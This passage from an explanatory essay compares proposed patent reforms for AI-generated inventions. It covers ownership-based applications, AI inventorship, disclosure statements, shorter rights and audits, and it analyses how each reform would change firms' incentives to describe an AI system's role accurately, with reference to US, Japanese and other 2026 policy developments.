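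- Section 118 would let any "legal or equitable owner" apply, even one who had not received the rights from a human inventor. An equitable owner is someone whom a court would treat as entitled to property that is formally in another name.

Larkmoor could then patent LM-5 whether a chemist or the system had designed it. The molecule would still have to meet the other requirements for a patent, but no chemist would have to swear that she had invented it. Under the earlier illustrative figures, the value of an accurate account would rise from $60 million to $180 million, and Larkmoor would gain nothing by understating the system's role.

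The plan would also remove one reason not to exaggerate a system's autonomy, because publicity about the system could no longer endanger the patent. Little except securities and advertising law would then discourage exaggeration. Using the earlier illustrative figures of a $20 million gain and a $50 million penalty, a firm could expect to profit from exaggerating unless the chance of a penalty was at least 40%. Firms whose scientists did most of the work would be most tempted, since a firm whose system really had worked alone could raise the money truthfully.

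Goldstein and Holman considered a simpler amendment to section 282, which covers defences in patent suits. It would have stopped competitors from invalidating a patent claim conceived wholly or partly by AI on the sole ground that nobody had corrected the list of inventors. They rejected it because people who had invented nothing might then exaggerate or misrepresent their contributions. That seems right, since the law would still require a human name while removing the main risk of giving a false one. Section 282 already treats another duty this way. Applicants must describe the best way they know of carrying out their invention, but a competitor can no longer defeat a patent by showing that they didn't.

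The plan's main weakness is that it relies on ownership without explaining who first owns an invention that a machine conceived. Under present law a company traces its rights back to a human inventor, the rule under which Stanford lost its case against Roche. If a drug company rented Larkmoor's system and the system designed a molecule, both companies might claim to own it. Their contract could settle ownership between them, but it wouldn't bind outsiders, such as a hospital whose patient data the system had used.

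Human inventors could also lose out, because a researcher whose employer took credit for her idea could no longer check the patent application for her name. Congress could let contributors demand to be named, without making the patent depend on a complete list.

Allowing patents on things no human invented also faces a constitutional objection. The Constitution empowers Congress to protect "Authors and Inventors", and James Madison defended this power in 1788 by referring to the claims of "individuals". Goldstein and Holman reply that the text does not require inventors to be human, and that the appeals courts ruled against Thaler because of the wording of statutes. Congress could therefore try to allow such patents, but the Supreme Court has not said whether it would accept them.

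### Naming the AI and giving the patent to its owner

Ryan Abbott and Stephen Thaler would still require patents to list an inventor, but would allow that inventor to be a machine and grant the patent to the machine's owner. Owners could then admit that a machine had done the work without losing the patent. But firms could also use such patents to overstate their systems' autonomy.

It is also unclear who should count as the owner. When the Tokyo District Court ruled against Thaler in 2024, it found no legal basis for choosing among the candidates, according to Mondaq's *The Tokyo District Court Holds an Artificial Intelligence System Cannot Be an Inventor*. The candidates included whoever held the rights to the software or hardware and whoever exclusively managed the system.

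Who gets the patent on an AI system's invention would affect what firms say about the system's role. If the patent went to the software's owner, a drug company that rented an AI system would lose the patent on a molecule by crediting the system with inventing it, so it would have a strong reason to name its own chemist as the inventor. The reform would then encourage firms that rent AI to understate its role, even as it removed the reason for firms that own AI to do so.

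Giving the patent to the user by default would avoid this problem. Developers might object that they built the inventive part, but they already charge for access and could negotiate for a share of any patent. Some probably would, and their customers would again have a reason to play down what the system did.

### A statement that cannot cost the firm its patent

Another proposal would require every applicant to state how it used AI, but the answer would not affect the patent's validity. Larkmoor might have to say who or what first proposed the structure of LM-5, how many candidates people examined and what they changed. These questions are easier to answer truthfully than "Did the AI invent it?" because they don't require a legal judgment.

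The law professor Tabrez Ebrahim makes a broader case for disclosure in *Professor Tabrez Ebrahim on Artificial Intelligence Inventions*. He warns that AI can generate inventions that look like human work and meet the requirements for a written description, although nobody has made them or shown that they work. Large numbers of them could overwhelm the patent office, and examiners can't be expected to spot them. Describing the AI system may not help, since outsiders often can't reproduce what a deep-learning model did.

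Ebrahim recommends incentives for fuller disclosure and a requirement to deposit data. Patent law already has a similar practice in biology, where applicants can deposit a sample of a microorganism they can't describe adequately in words. A data deposit could let researchers check a firm's account of its system. It could also expose valuable training data, which would make secrecy more attractive than a patent. Ebrahim leaves it to later research to determine whether inventors would choose patents or secrecy.

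*AI発明の保護に関して* (Mitsubishi UFJ Research and Consulting, 2026), a study for the Japan Patent Office, reports interviews with 11 companies and research institutes and five legal experts. Most of the companies opposed having to disclose AI use in patent applications. Some doubted that a disclosure rule would work, because a company's patent department might not get accurate information from its own inventors and applicants might not answer honestly. A few thought disclosure could become necessary if AI came to do more of the inventing.

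These firms would bear the burden of disclosure, and they have reason to doubt that honesty would serve them. If American law still required a human to conceive the invention, Larkmoor would harm itself by stating that its system had designed LM-5. A promise that the statement itself could not invalidate the patent would offer little protection, because the facts it disclosed still could. Congress could bar competitors from using the statement in court, much as judges exclude settlement offers presented as proof of fault. But a competitor that read the statement would still know which laboratory records to demand.

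The statement would therefore work best if Congress also let owners apply without naming an inventor. Larkmoor could then tell the truth without losing a patent. A fine for knowingly understating or overstating the system's role in the statement could also discourage exaggeration. Investors could compare the statement with the company's presentations.

American policy has moved the other way. The 2024 American guidance required applicants to declare significant contributions by AI, and the 2025 guidance dropped the requirement, according to a comparison in the Japan Patent Office's *特許制度に関する検討課題について* (2026). Applicants still owe the US patent office a general duty of candour.

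### A shorter right for AI-generated inventions

Ukraine already gives some computer-generated works a shorter and weaker right than copyright. A patent law could do the same by protecting human inventions for 20 years and AI-generated ones for, say, 15. The case for this is that an invention that cost less to make needs less of a reward. In Thaler's case, the Tokyo District Court mentioned the appropriate length of a patent as one of the difficulties of recognising AI inventors, according to Yabe (2025), in *AI as an Inventor of Patents?*

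If a firm that told the truth got a shorter patent rather than none, it would have less to gain from understating its system's role, though it might still gain a lot. Suppose LM-5 reached the market 11 years after Larkmoor filed its application. A 20-year patent would leave nine years of protected sales, while a 15-year patent would leave four. Larkmoor would lose five of those nine years by admitting that the system had designed the molecule.

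Officials would also have to decide how much human work earned the longer right. If one human change to the molecule were enough, Larkmoor could have a chemist make a trivial change to LM-5 and claim five more years. Requiring the human to contribute most of the invention would lead to arguments over percentages that nobody can measure. Every legal category has a boundary, and a smaller difference between the lengths of the two rights makes cheating less worthwhile, but five years is still a large difference for a successful drug.

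Lawmakers could avoid having to separate human from AI invention by rewarding firms for expensive testing instead of for the invention. The FDA's five-year bar on applications for generic copies works roughly like this, because it doesn't depend on who designed the drug. A longer bar would let a drug firm describe its AI accurately and still recover the cost of its trials. Patients and insurers would pay for this through higher prices, and the change wouldn't help firms whose inventions don't need official approval.

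### No right at all

Some people would leave AI-generated inventions free for everyone to use. Patents reward costly research with 20 years of exclusive rights, which raise prices and restrict later research. If AI makes inventing cheap, society may get the inventions without offering those rights.

Companies disagree about patents for AI-made inventions according to what they sell. A Japanese car company told the Japan Patent Office that it saw no need to give an AI an incentive. An electronics company feared that large American and Chinese firms with powerful AI would obtain huge numbers of patents and hold back Japanese businesses. A drug company wanted protection even for inventions that AI had made alone, because patents let it recover its investment.

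The drug company's objection is the strongest, since AI reduces the cost of discovering a drug much more than the cost of proving it works. Suppose a drug costs $400 million to develop, including $40 million for discovery. If AI cuts the cost of discovery by 90%, the total falls by only 9%. The argument for free use is more convincing for a software method that a firm can test in an afternoon. A separate reward for trials would meet much of the drug company's objection.

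But this proposal does little to encourage accuracy, because a firm gets a full patent if it says a human made the invention and nothing if it says a machine did. American patent law is already close to this.

A rule about prior art, the existing knowledge that an invention must differ from to earn a patent, could make accuracy more attractive. Most of the companies in the Japanese study thought that AI-generated documents should count as prior art if a skilled reader could make or use what they described. If the rule applied regardless of who or what wrote a document, nobody would have a reason to lie about its authorship.

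The other rule lets a firm keep using an invention that it was using, or preparing to use, before someone else applied to patent it. Japanese law gives this right to people who made the invention or learned of it from whoever did. Most of the companies and experts thought it should also cover inventions that AI had made alone. To rely on it, a firm might have to show that its system found the invention independently, so it would benefit from keeping complete AI logs. However, the right would not let the firm stop others from using the invention.

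### Keeping present law and auditing more

Governments could also keep the current rules and check more often whether applicants follow them. A patent office might choose applications at random, ask for AI logs and dated notes, and question the named inventors. In the Japanese study, 8 of the 11 companies and institutes saw no need to change the test for inventorship, and experts thought it flexible enough for inventions that people make with AI.

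Random audits would have to be very common to change the incentive. In Larkmoor's case, understating the system's part stops paying when the chance of exposure reaches about 57%. If the company already faced a 20% chance, the office would have to audit about 46% of applications and detect every understatement in them. If it audited only 5%, the cost of exposure, apart from the lost patent, would have to rise from $30 million to about $320 million.

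The office could save money by concentrating audits on patents that protect products on sale, such as the patents drug companies list with the FDA. But even perfect audits would make a false account less profitable without making an accurate one more valuable. Larkmoor's accurate account would still be worth $60 million, so the company might keep its next discovery secret. Auditors would also have to decide whether a chemist who recognised a molecule in the system's output had conceived it, a question American courts have not settled.

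The Japanese interviews suggest that some firms benefit from this uncertainty. Many asked for official guidance on who counts as the inventor when AI is involved, but many also worried that clearer and stricter rules would leave some inventions without a human inventor, and so without a patent. This is unusually direct evidence that firms see a risk in describing AI's role precisely, though it comes from a small group and concerns their fears rather than their actions.

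Buyers who followed Atamewan's advice to factor uncertainty about inventorship into the price would do some of the auditing themselves. But they mainly want the patent to remain valid, so they might pay just as much for a persuasive story about a human inventor as for a true one.

### Who would gain from each reform

| Reform | Likely winners | Likely losers |
|---|---|---|
| Owners apply without naming inventors | Firms with AI-designed products; patent lawyers | Competitors that attack patents over inventorship; employees who want credit |
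| AI named as inventor, patent to its owner | Firms that own AI systems | Firms that rent them |
| Statement of AI use that doesn't affect validity | Investors, researchers and policymakers | Applicants with poor records or something to hide |
| Shorter right for AI-generated inventions | Makers of cheap copies; firms that would otherwise get nothing | Firms whose products take many years to test |
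| No right | Firms that copy or build on AI output; consumers of products that are cheap to develop | Drug companies |
| More audits | Firms with good records; lawyers and specialist auditors | Small firms that can't afford the paperwork |

Patent lawyers have a financial interest in several of these reforms, because more patentable inventions would mean more applications to draft. Goldstein and Holman wrote in their own names, but Sterne Kessler, a firm that drafts such applications, has published a summary of their plan. This interest doesn't make the argument wrong. The plan would also end some inventorship disputes that lawyers now charge for, and Goldstein and Holman oppose excusing false names, though many patent owners would want them excused.

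AI developers would gain most from a rule that gave them patents on whatever their systems invented for customers. Governments outside the United States and China might hesitate to adopt such a rule, for the same reason as the Japanese electronics company.

### What governments are considering in late 2026

The United States Congress has been working on other patent questions. IPO's *119th Congress — IP Legislation Overview* (2026), a list of bills from a trade association of patent owners, includes the Patent Eligibility Restoration Act, which concerns what kinds of things people can patent, not who counts as an inventor. A Senate committee held a hearing on the bill in July, and it was still in committee in August.

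*Senate IP Subcommittee Focuses on Fee-Setting, PTAB Rule in USPTO Oversight Hearing* (McDermott, 2026) reports that a September Senate hearing with John Squires, the head of the patent office, focused on fees and a rule about challenging patents. In a November speech, *IP at a Crossroads*, Stewart (2026), a former acting head of the office, urged Congress to set lasting rules on eligibility, challenges and remedies. The Congressional Research Service has prepared a briefing for Congress that includes options on AI and patents, but inventorship does not appear to be one of Congress's priorities. Any bill not passed by early January 2027 will lapse when the new Congress begins.

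Patent offices have mostly issued guidance and left the statutes unchanged. In December 2024 China published trial guidelines under which a person can be the inventor of an AI-assisted invention if they contribute creatively to its essential features. In 2025 Australia's examination manual gained text similar to the American guidance that Squires later withdrew. Britain consulted on changing its law in 2021 and decided to wait. South Korea now has guidance on the human contribution needed to protect AI-assisted inventions, designs and creative works (Son, 2026, *Korean IP policy for AI-assisted output clarifies the standard of human contribution*).

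Japan has discussed legislation more openly. According to Yabe, its government's intellectual property plan of June 2025 raised the possibility of recognising an AI as an inventor if it could set the problem, select solutions and evaluate whether they worked. The plan also listed people who might qualify as inventors, including those who choose the training data, write the prompts or review the output. It called for careful discussion of who should own the patents.

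After Japan's Supreme Court dismissed Thaler's appeal in March 2026, SOFTIC hoped that legislation would settle whether patents should protect AI inventions. Three months later, the Japan Patent Office instead asked its advisory committee to study further how capable AI was, how likely it was to invent alone in future, and what other countries were doing.

The office had reasons to be cautious. Japanese industries disagreed about whether AI inventions needed protection, and the United States had just reversed its own guidance. One drug company suggested starting with guidelines and changing them as events developed. Guidelines would be easier to reverse than a new law, but they can't remove the requirement for a human inventor, and that requirement gives Japanese firms a reason to understate the AI's part.
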